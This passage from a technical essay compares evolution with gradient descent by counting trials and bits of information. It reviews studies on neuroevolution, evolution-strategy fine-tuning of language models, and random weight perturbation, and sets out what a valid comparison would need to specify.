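The simplest argument that evolution did more than gradient descent is that it involved more trials. A population of 10,000 over 500 million one-year generations contains 5 trillion lives. At Pope's figure of two brain updates per second, those lives would include about 3 × 10^20 updates. Pythia's training covered 200 billion tokens, using the round figures above.

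How much information a search gains from lives, tokens or computation depends on its method. Blind guessing takes about 2^n attempts to find an outcome with n bits of selected information, so five trillion independent guesses would yield about 42 bits, and even 10^40 would yield only about 133. Kimura's estimate for roughly five trillion lives is 100 million bits. Selection can gain far more than guessing because it keeps earlier improvements and builds on them.

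The number of trials sets an upper limit on how much information a process can gain, but the process can stay far below that limit. Pope thinks evolution did, since he calls its use of computation "shockingly inefficient". Evolution could therefore have used an enormous amount of computation and gained only a modest amount of information.

Such a total would instead help estimate how much computation someone would need to repeat evolution's search. That estimate would be in units of computation, and readers could infer little from it about how improbable the result was or how much it depended on the environment.

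### Mutation and gradient descent on the same network

Comparisons between genomes and networks vary many factors at once. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) make a more controlled comparison by using mutation and gradient descent to train the same network on the same task from the same starting weights.

This version of neuroevolution uses a single network instead of a population. At each step, the program adds a small random number to each weight and measures the loss U. It always accepts the mutation if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it accepts the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), so it accepts harmful mutations less often when β is larger.

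For very small mutations, Whitelam and colleagues prove that the weights x follow

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise

where σ is the typical size of a mutation and ∇U is the gradient of the loss. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. The program never calculates a gradient, but it accepts downhill mutations more often than uphill ones, and the difference produces an average drift down the slope. If it rejects every harmful mutation, the drift still points downhill but its speed no longer depends on the steepness of the slope.

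The researchers tested the result on a network with 90 weights that learned a sine wave. Single neuroevolution runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. For a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs also followed gradient descent closely. Neuroevolution stopped matching gradient descent when mutations were too large.

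Each mutation step in the main tests covered a tenth of the distance of a gradient step. By the end of the comparison with the small network, gradient descent had taken a million steps and each neuroevolution run had taken 10 million, so the 1,000 runs in the average needed 10 billion mutations in total. A gradient step takes only a few times as much computation as a single measurement of the loss.

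Capacity is identical for both methods because the network is the same. Selected information is also nearly the same for the average neuroevolution network and the gradient-descent network, because their weights, and therefore their local volumes, are nearly the same. Neuroevolution used its extra evaluations to estimate the slope without calculating it, and they did not make the result any more improbable.

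A single neuroevolution run differs from gradient descent because its noise is independent of the data. This noise makes the results of reruns vary more, which would usually lower the KL divergence from the baseline. It also reduces transmitted information by making the training data harder to infer from the final weights. Neuroevolution can therefore end up with less information of both kinds, even though it uses more trials.

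This is a poor model of natural evolution, which has populations and recombination, and acts on the genes that build brains rather than directly on neural connections. Whitelam and colleagues note that more elaborate evolutionary methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

### Evolution strategies for language models

An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on a task. It then shifts the original weights toward the noise in the copies that scored well and away from the noise in those that scored badly.

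*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights, but Qiu and colleagues needed only 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that use gradients.

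| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |

Each update changed billions of weights but depended on the task only through 30 scores. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues stored only the seeds that generate the noise, so someone with the current model and the seeds could reconstruct an update from the 30 scores alone. At 16 bits per score, the scores transmit at most 480 bits of information about the task per update. The number of parameters that change is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learns in a training step.

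Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate how accurately such scores estimate the gradient. For one table of m × n weights, a locally straight slope and N random directions, each tested forwards and backwards, the expected squared error is about

(mn + 1)/N × (length of the gradient)²

A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has nearly 17 million entries. With 30 directions, the squared error of the gradient estimate is about 560,000 times the squared length of the gradient. With 17 million directions, the typical error is still as large as the gradient, and reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes a hundred times as many directions.

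Fine-tuning with 30 copies therefore can't depend on an accurate gradient at each step. Errors partly cancel over many updates, and a model that has already learned a great deal may need only a rough estimate of the gradient, though training from scratch requires a more accurate one.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 mutated copies per update. Their method, EGGROLL, makes this practical by building the noise for each table of weights from a few columns and rows, so that the copies can share most of the computation. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of a different design that they trained by gradient descent. With only two copies per update, the evolution strategy did much worse.

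The largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent. Both methods received the same amount of text per update, so the million copies multiplied the trials without adding data. The result shows that evolution strategies can train a language model from random weights, but not that they learn better from the same text, because the network designs differed and the comparison used a basic form of gradient descent.

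EGGROLL was also competitive in fine-tuning. With the same hardware and time, it brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23%. One reason is that EGGROLL needs no memory for gradients, so the hardware could run 1,024 attempts at once instead of 64.

The number of trials also depends on the details of the method. EGGROLL tests each random direction twice, once forwards and once backwards. Kaya and Hashemi replaced the second test with a comparison against the average score of the other copies, which leaves the average update unchanged. For the same number of evaluations, this halved the squared error in the layers they studied. It gave significantly better results in 11 of 14 fine-tuning tests with equal running time, and was never significantly worse.

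The match with gradient descent again depends on small mutations. Sarkar and colleagues prove that EGGROLL's update approaches the gradient if the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows. Kaya and Hashemi construct an example with larger noise in which the simplest version of EGGROLL moves away from a local optimum.

### A few bits from a trained network

If a rough update can improve a trained model, random changes to its weights might sometimes improve it too. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of trained language models and measured how often this improved performance on a task. The share of improved copies rose steadily with model size. Most of the improved copies got better at some tasks and worse at others.

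Gan and Isola then tried 5,000 random changes to a model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. For the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy. Part of the gain, as with some of the other methods, came from better formatting of the answers instead of better reasoning. The vote also means the final system needs more computation to run, because it must generate 50 answers to every question.

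The best of 5,000 random changes has about 12 bits of selected information relative to the trained model plus noise. Relative to random initialization, the same network would have those bits plus everything the original training contributed, which was over a billion bits even for the small Pythia model. Specifying which 50 of the 5,000 changes to keep takes about 400 bits, so the whole fine-tuning procedure could transmit at most about 400 bits about its training problems.

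Random guessing works only if good solutions are common near the trained weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search with 300 random changes at each of several noise levels. In 12 of 18 models, the search found versions that were better at school mathematics problems. For the three behaviours that tolerated the least change in the weights, it found no improved versions in any model. A few hundred guesses can be expected to find outcomes of up to about eight bits, or a probability of 1 in 256. Finding anything much rarer requires a search that builds on partial success.

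### What a valid comparison must specify

Comparing evolution and gradient descent in bits requires specifying the quantity and, for stored information, whether it means capacity or encoding length. It also requires specifying the object, because a genome, a gene pool, a brain, a full set of weights and a fine-tuning update can all be counted as "what was learned", and they differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

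To compare selected information, an analyst needs to specify a baseline, a definition of success and a tolerance for both evolution and network training. The starting points should be comparable, so a network that begins with random weights should not be compared with an animal lineage that begins with working cells. The two figures should also describe the same kind of result, either single outcomes or distributions over reruns. Tolerances are hard to match across such different systems, but the analyst can at least report how much the answer changes when the tolerances vary.

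Measuring transmitted information requires a list of possible environments or datasets and a probability for each. It also requires specifying what the observer already knows. For example, 480 bits can describe an update to billions of weights, but only to someone who has the earlier model and the random seeds.

A comparison of rates requires a unit of time or effort, and a reason for matching a generation to an update or a life to a token. It should also distinguish estimates from limits. For example, the 600 bits per generation is an upper limit on selection, so a process that gains 1,000 bits per step is faster than selection, but one that gains 100 bits may be faster or slower.

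Researchers could meet these conditions with small networks. They could train the same network design by gradient descent and by an evolutionary method, using the same distribution of starting weights and many training sets from one source. Every run would stop at the same loss. They could then compare the selected information of single outcomes by measuring local volumes at a common tolerance. Repeated runs on each training set would show how much of the result was accidental, and differences in results between training sets could be used to estimate transmitted information. The number of evaluations would be reported separately.

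To study natural evolution, researchers can rerun experiments with microbes or digital organisms and choose the environments. They can't do either for the human lineage, so its row for transmitted information will stay empty until someone specifies which other histories were possible.
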